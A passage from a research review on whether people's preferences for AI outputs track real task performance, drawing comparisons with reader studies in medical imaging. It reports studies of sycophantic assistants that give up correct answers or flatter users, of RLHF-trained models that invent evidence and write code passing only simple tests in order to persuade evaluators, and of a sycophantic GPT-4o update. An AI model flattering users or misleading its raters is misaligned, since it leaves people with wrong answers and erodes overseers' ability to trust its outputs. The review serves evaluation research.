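The outlining test had a different weakness, which was that its score could not reflect what a set of scans lacked. Deo and colleagues removed every scan with the rarest form of one brain artery, about a fifth of the set, and the predicted Dice score fell only from 0.907 to 0.904. When they replaced 45% of the scans with copies of training images, it was 0.909. FID improved in both cases, although the sets had become less useful. The Dice score barely changed because the outlining software had already learned from real scans and examined the new ones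 one at a time. Adamkiewicz and colleagues similarly found that a network trained on real photographs could recognise generated images that made very poor training data. Investigators therefore have to train a model on synthetic scans to find out whether they are good for training.

### Generators tuned on clinical feedback

A more direct way to study preference training is to compare the same generator before and after it. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) did this with images of single bone-marrow cells. They trained a generator on 2,048 real images of 16 cell types. A pathologist then checked 3,936 generated cells against seven criteria, such as the shape of the nucleus, and rejected any that looked wrong for their stated type. The team trained a reward model on these verdicts and used it to tune the generator.

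They then trained classifiers on images from each version and tested them on 512 real cells that a group of pathologists had labelled by consensus. The F1 score combines the share of each cell type that the classifier found with the share of its answers that were right:

| Training images | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Generated, before feedback | 60.3 |
| Generated, after automatic feedback from a classifier | 63.5 |
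| Generated, after the pathologist's feedback | 71.8 |
| Generated, after the pathologist's feedback and extra training of the reward model on real cells | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The full method closed more than four-fifths of the gap in task performance between generated and real images. Ratings improved too. In a new round, the pathologist accepted 75% of cells from the tuned generator and 21% from the original. Coverage, a measure of variety, rose from 57% to 85%, even though the pathologist had judged cells one at a time.

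In the first round, 38% of the original generator's cells passed. The drop to 21% is far too large to be chance, so the standard for passing had probably become stricter. This doesn't undermine the comparison within the second round, but it shows why a test against fixed labels is useful.

The feedback probably helped because the pathologist was checking whether a cell had the right features for its type, which is what the classifier had to learn, rather than whether the image was attractive. Some of the gain may have come from the network underlying the reward model, which could already classify cells. But automatic feedback from a classifier helped much less, so the pathologist's knowledge seems to have mattered most.

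Three newer projects apply related methods to larger generators. For *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected preference data from physicians, who chose which of two images better matched a description such as "Age above 75, Demented". For brain scans, the physicians looked for signs such as widened grooves in the brain's surface. *FairGen* aims to produce more images of under-represented patients, so it also samples rare groups more often and includes a training term meant to increase diversity.

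Li and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of real and generated images and tested them on skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI. For skin disease, they measured how much the rate of predicted diagnoses differed between skin tones. The gap was 18.2 with real images alone, 25.0 after adding images from ordinary Stable Diffusion, and 4.5 with FairGen. This measure doesn't depend on whether the diagnoses matched the reference labels. They also reported measures that do, including the gap in sensitivity between skin tones, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7. On chest X-rays, the AUC for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74, close to the figure for women.

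These tests measure performance on a clinical task against a reference standard, though the observer is software. They don't show how much the physicians' preferences contributed, because FairGen changed several things at once, including how the classifier weighted each group of patients.

Li and colleagues also asked experts which of two images, one real and one generated, better showed the features of a disease. The experts chose the generated image in 17 of 20 skin pairs, 11 of 20 chest X-ray pairs and 5 of 20 MRI pairs. The real skin photographs showed patients who had the disease, so the experts' preference for the generated ones may mean that the generator produces textbook cases and leaves out the less typical ones that a classifier also needs to learn.

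The reward in Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, came from AI models instead of clinicians. One model wrote a description of each training image and a checklist for each disease. Another scored how well a generated image matched the description, the checklist and a real example, and how clearly it showed the right diagnosis. The team tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to raise the combined score, then trained classifiers on batches that were 20% synthetic. The table compares CRAFT with the best method that did not use a reward:

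| Test images | Accuracy without reward | Accuracy with CRAFT | Approximate gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease | 65.6% | 66.4% | 25 of 3,100 |
| Chest X-ray | 56.6% | 57.0% | 2 of 495 |
| Breast tissue | 79.5% | 83.8% | 45 of 1,041 |
| Retina (glaucoma) | 79.1% | 80.1% | 2 of 196 |

Only the breast-tissue result is a substantial improvement, and the reward may not account for all of it. CRAFT also used longer prompts than the method it was compared with, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that longer prompts alone can improve training data.

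Two physicians ranked images from CRAFT and its competitors for 100 chest X-ray cases, and put CRAFT first in 67% of them. Despite this preference, the classifier showed no clear gain on chest X-rays, with only about two more correct answers in 495. The physicians may have noticed genuine improvements that make little difference to the classifier when four-fifths of its training images are real.

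In *MedicalDPO*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used preference optimisation without collecting human preferences. Their generator takes a CT scan and estimates what a positron emission tomography (PET) scan of the same patient would show. PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, which often collects in tumours. The generator produced 20 candidates for each CT slice, and the team compared them with the patient's real PET scan on four measures, including SSIM and the overlap of the brightest regions. They used a pair of candidates for training only if one beat the other on all four measures.

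The best candidate often depended on the measure used. The same candidate scored best on both overlap of the brightest regions and SSIM in only 16% of cases. Requiring agreement on all four measures therefore made it harder for the generator to improve one at the expense of the others.

Tuning on these pairs alone tripled one of the two generators' average error per pixel, from 711 to 2,143, and lowered its SSIM from 0.84 to 0.51. Direct preference optimisation rewards a model for widening the gap between the better and the worse candidate, and a model can do that while getting worse at both. When Zhang and colleagues combined direct preference optimisation with the generator's original training objective, its error fell from 711 to 617, and the other generator's fell from 751 to 712.

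These results come from image metrics on 246 slices, and two of the four metrics, SSIM and average error, were also used to help choose the training pairs. The study didn't test performance on a clinical task, so a small tumour could be missing from a generated PET scan without much effect on the scores. One such test could ask readers to find tumours in the generated scans, with the patients' real PET scans as the reference standard. Zhang and colleagues leave that kind of lesion-level analysis to future work.

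## Do people do better work with the assistants they prefer?

With a text assistant, investigators can ask people which output they prefer and then measure how well the same people work with it. Balepur, Shu and colleagues did this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), using step-by-step plans for answering hard questions. Half of the 300 questions were maths problems, and the rest were trivia questions that required linking several facts, such as which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Language models wrote two plans for each question without giving away the answer.

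The 126 users read both plans for a question, chose the one they thought would help them more, and then received one of the two at random. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to find the answer.

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. To allow for differences in ability, Balepur and colleagues estimated a skill θ for each user and a difficulty β for each combination of question and plan, using

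P(correct at first try) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

where γ is how sharply the combination separates strong users from weak ones. When γ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the user competing against the question. A second formula did the same for the time users took. The plan with the lower difficulty counted as the more helpful one.

Most users preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Six reward models picked the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time and matched the users' preference 53% to 67% of the time.

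These figures probably understate how well people chose. Users followed each plan only about seven times on average, so which one looked more helpful was often due to chance. If users would get 80% of answers right with one plan and 70% with the other, seven attempts at each would identify the better plan only about 67% of the time. Someone who always chose the better plan would therefore appear to be right only about that often.

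Another comparison avoids this problem. Balepur and colleagues assigned plans at random, so they could compare users who got the plan they had chosen with users who got the one they had rejected. The two groups' accuracy and speed were mostly similar. Users had read both plans, so they might have borrowed ideas from the one they preferred, but comparing the plans had little effect on their success.

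Some flaws appeared only when people used the plans. One plan told users to find Andrew Stanton's "biggest box office hit", and the other told them to find his major films. Users preferred the first, but five of those who followed it typed the phrase into the search tool and got an irrelevant page. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. Users also favoured shorter plans, which was partly sensible for trivia because shorter plans did help there, but no surface feature predicted which maths plans would help.

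Users made these choices before trying either plan. The votes that developers collect for reward models often have the same limitation, since a person can pick a reply without acting on it. People who have worked with an assistant have more evidence on which to base a preference.

### Partners in a game

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 287 people to choose between AI partners after playing a computer game with them. The person and the AI each caught moving targets worth different numbers of points, and their shared goal was the highest team score. All five AI partners used the same planning algorithm. One of them, called Ignorant, ignored what the person was doing and often took targets the person was chasing. The other four left those targets alone, and three of them had another restriction, such as staying in the other half of the playing area.

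People chose the partner called Ignorant in only 20% of pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. Yet its team score was the best when targets were scarce and very close to the best when they were plentiful. Neither the person's score nor the partner's predicted which partner people chose. People preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, partners that took fewer of their targets.

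People preferred the considerate partners to Ignorant. When targets were scarce, they also scored more points themselves with any of the considerate partners than with Ignorant, but the team as a whole did not score more.

Designers could get most of the benefits of both a well-liked partner and a high-scoring one. Omit, the simplest considerate partner, accommodated the person only by avoiding targets they were already going to catch. People chose it in 65% of pairings when targets were scarce and 62% when they were plentiful. Its team score was a close second with scarce targets and slightly ahead of Ignorant's with plentiful ones, though that lead could be due to chance.

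### Assistants that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them when criticism would be more useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the baseline no special instructions. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. They instructed the soft-sycophantic persona to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree even if that meant misstating the facts.

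Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. In one test, the model answered a question and then faced repeated challenges in favour of a wrong answer. In another, it read two versions of a personal conflict, each told from one side, and could tell both people that they were not to blame. Two studies with people followed, and the table includes one result from each:

| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
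|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Conflicts in which it cleared both sides | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Average gain in writing score (scale 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

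The personas knew about equally much, as the first row shows, but differed greatly in how readily they gave up a correct answer.

In the first user study, 200 people each talked to one persona about three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. They then rated the persona on five-point scales. The objective persona scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. People also found it less respectful and less satisfying than either sycophantic persona. But they did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the baseline, which was already quite sycophantic. In a separate test with two possible answers, the baseline gave the one that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time.

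There was no detectable difference between personas in how often people changed their opinions. Their confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, though the evidence for an overall difference between personas was borderline. It is unclear whether a drop in confidence is good or bad, because none of the policy questions had a correct answer.

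In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas, which could comment on the drafts but not rewrite them. A language model then graded the drafts using the scoring guide for an English-language test, with no information about which persona had helped.

Final quality did not differ significantly. After adjusting for the first draft, emails written with the objective persona scored 0.03 points higher than with the baseline (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). A large difference is therefore unlikely, but feedback raised scores by only 0.30 points on average across all personas, so a benefit of 0.18 from more candid feedback would still matter. The emails may also have been too easy to write for better feedback to make much difference.

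The study shows that people can prefer a less accurate model, but not that they did worse work with the assistants they liked. The ratings came from policy discussions, the accuracy figures from automated tests, and the writing scores from a different group of people. The study also doesn't show that participants knowingly chose wrong answers over right ones. The instructions changed the assistant's warmth and tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself. If so, developers could make an accurate assistant more popular by having it disagree more warmly.

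Sycophancy is more likely to harm people's work when they start with a mistaken belief and depend on the assistant to correct it. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 study by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help could stop novices from correcting misconceptions in a technical task.

### Feeling helped and being helped

Even when people rate their own results, they may overlook how using the assistant has affected their skills. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied this with the board game Othello, in which the player with more discs at the end wins. In the study, 111 people played the end of one game with help from an assistant that knew the best next move, then the ends of two more without help. Another 100 people played all three without help.

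In the first game, people's impressions were right on average. Those with the assistant rated their own performance higher and finished with 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without. In the later games, the assistant group did not play measurably better, averaging 0.25 more discs per game (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09), but still rated its success higher, at 2.95 out of 7 compared with 2.51.

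Within the assisted group, the people who later played better on their own had rated their assisted performance lower than the others did (2.72 against 3.66) and found the assistant slightly harder to use. One participant asked about general strategy but never asked for a move, lost the assisted game badly with 19 of the 64 discs, and called the assistant unhelpful. This player then tied for the best unassisted score in the study. Another asked where to play and then just typed "now?" for each remaining move. That player won narrowly, rated the result 6 out of 7, and then did poorly without the assistant.

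The low ratings may well have been accurate. People who did well with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31), so many of the later high scorers had played worse in the first game. Asking for moves was associated with better play at the time and worse play later, while explaining one's own reasoning was associated with better play later. The ratings therefore seem to have reflected immediate performance, which is the right measure for someone who will always have the assistant but a poor one for a student who must take an exam without it.

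This part of the study was observational, so people who were already inclined to think hard about the board may have talked more about their reasoning and learned more anyway. The comparison of ratings was also one of 14 exploratory tests, which were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

People can also misjudge the immediate benefit. In early 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

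Those tools are now out of date, and METR thinks that AI probably does speed developers up today. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true benefit could be much larger, because the developers' preference for AI interfered with measuring it. Some refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

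Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents thought the value of their work had increased less, with median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. The difference makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. Seven people estimated at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public output from the work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

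METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR knows of no other study that compared developers' estimates with an experiment on the same people, so the evidence for the 40-point gap between belief and measurement comes from just 16 developers. The trial compared work with and without AI and did not test which assistant people prefer, but it shows that people can finish a task and still misjudge whether the tool helped.

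### Higher ratings from people who finish

Evidence from everyday use is more favourable to ratings. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 conversations with an assistant on Amazon's Alexa devices that guides people through recipes and home repairs. Users could rate it from 1 to 5 at the end. The average rating was 3.05 among people who never started a task, 3.84 among those who started one, and 4.17 among those who completed one.

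People may have rated the assistant highly because it helped them finish. It could also be that people who enjoy using an assistant are more likely to keep going to the last step. Or failed searches could affect both ratings and completion. If the assistant can't find the recipe somebody wants, that person will probably not start a task and will also give a low rating. Failed searches were the most common problem in the conversations that went badly.

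The link was also fairly weak for individual users. Their progress through the task correlated with their rating at only 0.26, and nothing else Ferreira and colleagues measured had a higher correlation. Only about one in six conversations received a rating. "Completed" means the user reached the end of the instructions, so the data cannot show whether the cooking or DIY project succeeded.

These results are compatible with those of Balepur and colleagues. Anyone can notice when an assistant fails to find a recipe, but choosing between two plans that both look workable is much harder. Ratings may therefore be good for separating assistants that work from those that don't, but poor for ranking several that mostly work.

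Ratings also depend on who gives them. Ferreira and colleagues asked three annotators to read 100 of the conversations and rate them from the user's point of view. The annotators agreed well with each other (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users (0.24). Developers who pay outsiders to judge transcripts may therefore get ratings that are consistent but a poor measure of user satisfaction.

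### How training could cause a gap

Training on ratings could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model.

The models answered questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more if they judged correctly. After the models were trained, evaluators accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs as correct, although the outputs were hardly any more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from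 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

A later attempt to reproduce part of this work failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs. For example, the software truncated about 35% of the programming prompts before they reached the model. A model given only part of a problem is unlikely to learn to solve it, but it can still learn to sound convincing. When they fixed the bugs and used a newer base model in one of the three experiments, training seemed to make the answers much more accurate.

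Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the effect depends on what the model can learn. The risk is greater when the task is too hard for the model and mistakes are hard for people to spot.

Training can also reward the wrong part of an answer when the preferred answer really is better. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, studied models that answer questions about medical images and write radiology reports. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives each report y an implicit reward

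r(y) = β Σ log(p(word) / p₀(word))

where p is the probability that the model now gives to each word, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. (Strictly, the sum is over tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two totals. Suppose one report is terse and correctly places a shadow in the left lung, while the other is wordier and wrongly says "right". The model could reach a difference of 2 by changing the probability of "left" alone or by slightly changing the probabilities of 20 stylistic words, and the loss would be 0.13 either way. The decisive word is therefore as easy to neglect under this loss as a four-millimetre metastasis is under mean squared error.

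Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained a model in three ways and tested each version on the same correct chest X-ray reports. For each report, they recorded which version gave the most reward to the medical words. The DPO version came first for 14% of reports, a variant that gives more weight to clinically important pairs for 27%, and the team's own method for 59%. For non-medical words, DPO came first most often, at 36% of reports.

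In another experiment, the preferred answers were reference texts, which tended to be shorter than the model's own. As DPO training went on, the model got better at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers and matched the length of the references, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

These experiments show that a training method can learn style from pairs in which the preferred answer is medically better. The same could happen with radiologists' real preferences if the reports they choose also tend to differ in length or layout from those they reject. The experiments don't show that radiologists care more about style than content, because no radiologist expressed a preference in them.

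The team's method removes this shortcut by editing only the clinically important words, so both reports in a pair have the same style. It rewards the model only for those words, and also trains it not to favour the correct answer when noise hides the relevant part of the image. Across tests of question answering and report writing, the method scored 5.3 points higher than DPO with one model and 4.7 points higher with another. Ordinary DPO raised the first model's average from 61.2 to 64.5, but the second model's fell from 63.2 to 62.7.

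## Where does the comparison with medical imaging break down?

Unlike a CT scan, which can misrepresent the patient, a generated picture of a fox reading a newspaper has no real subject to check it against. Medical imaging has both kinds of picture. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that restore scans from poor measurements and models that synthesise new scans to enlarge a training set. It proposes judging generative models on pixel-level fidelity, realism and clinical relevance. Pixel-level fidelity needs a true image to compare with, which a wholly invented scan doesn't have.

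A reconstruction that adds a groove to the brain is wrong, because processing cannot add information about the patient. But an image generator has to make up whatever the prompt leaves open, so if the prompt asks for a fox, adding a scarf is usually fine.

### Which outputs can be wrong?

A prompt often fixes some of the picture and leaves the rest open. To allow for this when training their image generator, Ban and colleagues used a language model to sort prompts into strict, neutral and open, and penalised unrequested content only when the prompt was strict. They argue that if somebody asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding a woman or some flowers is a legitimate creative choice. Two team members labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict, so for about one prompt in ten it is debatable whether an addition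 counts as a mistake.

Other additions are clearly mistakes. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. A generator tuned on the preference model HPSv3 added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

Factual answers and code changes are more like scans because they can be checked against a reference standard. A drug has an official dose, and a bug fix either works or doesn't. But the reference standard can be poor here too. OpenAI points out in an article on coding evaluations that programmers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. A biopsy, by contrast, can confirm a tumour however the radiologist found it.

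Investigators therefore have to decide whether the output for each request can be wrong before they choose how to measure its quality. An average preference score over all requests mixes cases where preference is the right measure with cases where it may hide errors.

### When being liked is the purpose

A liver scan is made for diagnosis, but people ask generative models for jokes, bedtime stories and birthday cards, which are meant to be enjoyed. A joke succeeds if the reader finds it funny, so for such requests a preference rating is itself a measure of task performance. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) goes further and calls human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversations.

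The rating should come from the person the output is for, because Ferreira and colleagues found that outside annotators were poor judges of users' satisfaction. But design work often has a purpose beyond pleasing that person. A shop owner may love a new logo that customers can't read from across the street, and the owner's rating would not reveal the problem.

### Training on the ratings

Radiologists mostly rate finished imaging methods. If they slightly prefer a method that hides small lesions, a hospital may buy it, but their ratings don't make the method hide more lesions. Training a generative model on ratings, however, can make a flaw more common if raters prefer outputs that have it.

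A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 50% of the time, gives an obviously wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives a wrong but convincing answer 10% of the time. Raters choose a correct answer over an obviously wrong one in 99% of comparisons. They choose a convincing wrong answer over a correct one in 60%, perhaps because it sounds more definite. The developers train the model on a reward r that copies these choices perfectly, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. The best the model can then do is to produce each answer with probability

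p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β)

where p₀ is its original probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference is a difference in r of about 0.41. The results are:

| Training | Correct | Obviously wrong | Wrong but convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Gentle (β = 1) | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Stronger (β = 0.2) | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Strongest (β = 0.1) | 8% | 0% | 92% |

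Gentle training makes the model much more accurate, because it removes mistakes that raters can see. Stronger training makes it less accurate than it was before training, even though raters like its answers more and more. Collecting more votes would not help, since the reward already matches the raters' choices exactly.

The remaining errors also become harder to catch. Raters could have spotted four-fifths of the original errors, but after the model is gently trained on their ratings, they would miss nearly all that are left. So if developers find that ratings agree with accuracy before training, they can't assume this will still be true afterwards.

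Real raters may have biases of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that people who are tired, or who struggle to judge the content, may fall back on assuming that longer is better. Wen and colleagues distinguish between fooling the reward model and fooling people. People can reject an output that fools only the reward model as soon as they see it, but they have no reason to reject one that fools them too. Chandna and colleagues found bugs that cast doubt on whether Wen and colleagues' own experiment showed the second kind. Using several reward models at once is only a partial remedy, according to Hong and colleagues, and it can't correct a mistake that all the raters make.

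Radiology has a slower version of this feedback. Some suppliers adjust mammogram processing to suit local radiologists, and complaints about waxy CT images influenced the next generation of software. But manufacturers take years to produce a few versions, while a generator in training adjusts to its reward thousands of times. In this respect, the comparison probably understates the risk for generative models, at least where raters can't see the errors. Developers who also train on checkable answers have a signal that penalises convincing mistakes.

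### Too many tasks to test

A general-purpose assistant may have to explain a tax form, fix a program or comfort someone who is grieving, and nobody can run a reader study for every such use. In Hillis and Schartz's example, a study with five readers needed 213 cases, or 2,130 readings, to compare two methods on one task. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites GDPval, an OpenAI test that covers work from 44 occupations, as a step towards realistic evaluation. At 2,130 readings per task, testing just one task from each occupation would take nearly 94,000 readings. Developers would then have to repeat the study for each new version, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

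Radiology has the same problem with scanners and has not solved it. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging devices enter the US market with a very general stated purpose, such as producing images of the entire body. The manufacturer usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and supports this with laboratory tests and overall assessments of image quality, generally without results for specific clinical tasks. A manufacturer that wants to claim the device is good for a particular task can submit evidence for it. Doctors therefore can't assume anybody has tested a scanner for the use they have in mind.

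Many scanner tasks depend on seeing something small or faint against a noisy background, so physicists can use a few well-chosen phantoms to learn a fair amount about how well a scanner will show many diseases. It is much less clear what an assistant's tasks have in common, when they range from filling in a tax form to planning a funeral. On the other hand, a computer can mark thousands of maths answers in minutes, whereas radiologists have to read every scan. Automatic tests therefore make assistants much cheaper to assess, but they measure what the model does alone and not how well a person works with it.

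Tests that are easy to run are often narrow. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. One of the paper's examples is a maths exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers. A task-based assessment has little advantage over measuring preference if its task is very different from the one people care about.

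### Effects that last beyond the session

A reader study ends when the radiologist gives an answer, but an assistant can also change what its user can do later or believes.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and randomly assigned some of them an assistant that knew the answers, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these three problems, compared with 74% for the others. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the study excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant helped weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked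 the assistant for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints, but participants were not randomly assigned to these groups.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so the result is weak evidence about lasting skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a longer-term trial by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Karny and colleagues that found an immediate benefit and no later loss of skill. According to the same paper, the recent experiments it reviews do not by themselves establish lasting harm.

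Losing a skill is not always bad. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They were more concerned about conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which the person hands moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.

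In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret, the share was well below average. Ratings were thus low only when users had noticed the harm. The evidence is limited, because users chose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. A preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged potentially harmful replies.

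Radiologists' ratings can't capture effects like these, and neither can their detection scores. To measure them, investigators have to test people again later.

### The case for relying on preference

Developers have good reasons to ask people what they like, because testing every task is so hard. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for the text version of Arena, where visitors type any request and vote on the replies. In nine months it collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in more than 100 languages. No team of test writers could think of so many kinds of request. The requests are also new, whereas the questions in a fixed benchmark can leak into a model's training data. Voting also doesn't require a definitive right answer, which is sometimes unattainable for many complex tasks. Chiang and colleagues report that the visitors' votes agreed well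 with those of experts.

Researchers seem to find this persuasive. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed only about eight computer scientists, but all of them preferred rankings based on such votes to rankings based on fixed tests, though they also saw weaknesses in the votes. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) even treats preference as the standard and adjusts benchmarks to predict it better.

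Preference also lets users decide what matters. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues that people value speed and energy use as well as accuracy, and weigh them differently, so a ranking by accuracy alone can be a poor guide to what they want. A user may sensibly choose a fast model that is right 90% of the time over a slow one that is right 95% of the time.

Finally, people can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. The company's automatic tests generally looked good, and none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

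The same episode is also the best evidence against this argument. OpenAI released the new version partly because users had liked it in a trial, then withdrew it within days. The company had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and believes this probably made the flattery worse. Human judgement did detect an unlisted harm, but it was the judgement of experts asking whether the model behaved as it should, while users' approval of the model favoured releasing it.

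The other advantages also have limits. Votes are cheap to collect and broad, but agreement between voters and experts doesn't prove that either group was right, particularly if the experts also judged by reading. Approval rates also drift as voters' standards change, unlike detection rates measured against biopsies. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed fixed versions of models on the same website and found that people's standards rose over time. This matters little when two models are compared on the same day, but a falling approval rate therefore doesn't show that a model has got worse.

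Respect for users' aims is the hardest argument to answer, and in many cases it supports testing for accuracy. A nurse who asks for a dose wants the right one. If she prefers a reply with the wrong dose, she doesn't know it is wrong, and a test that catches the mistake serves her aim. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that preferences mix people's values with other signals and that companies have learned to exploit this.

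Testing for accuracy doesn't help when a user knowingly prefers to hear that they were right in an argument with their sister. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant should meet the standards of its role, much as people expect of a good human assistant, and that everyone affected should help to set them. A developer that set the standards alone could replace the user's wishes with its own. People would have to agree on how frank an assistant should be, because no test can settle that question the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis.

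## How should a preference-optimised generator be assessed?

Suppose a company makes an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses, then trains it further on nurses' preferences. To find out whether this tuning helped, the company asks nurses to review answers from both versions and accept the ones they would act on. A pharmacist separately checks every answer against the official prescribing information and finds that each version is right 60% of the time. The nurses, who can't look anything up, make these decisions (the numbers are invented):

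| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 55% |
| All answers accepted | 60% | 76% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 20% | 29% |

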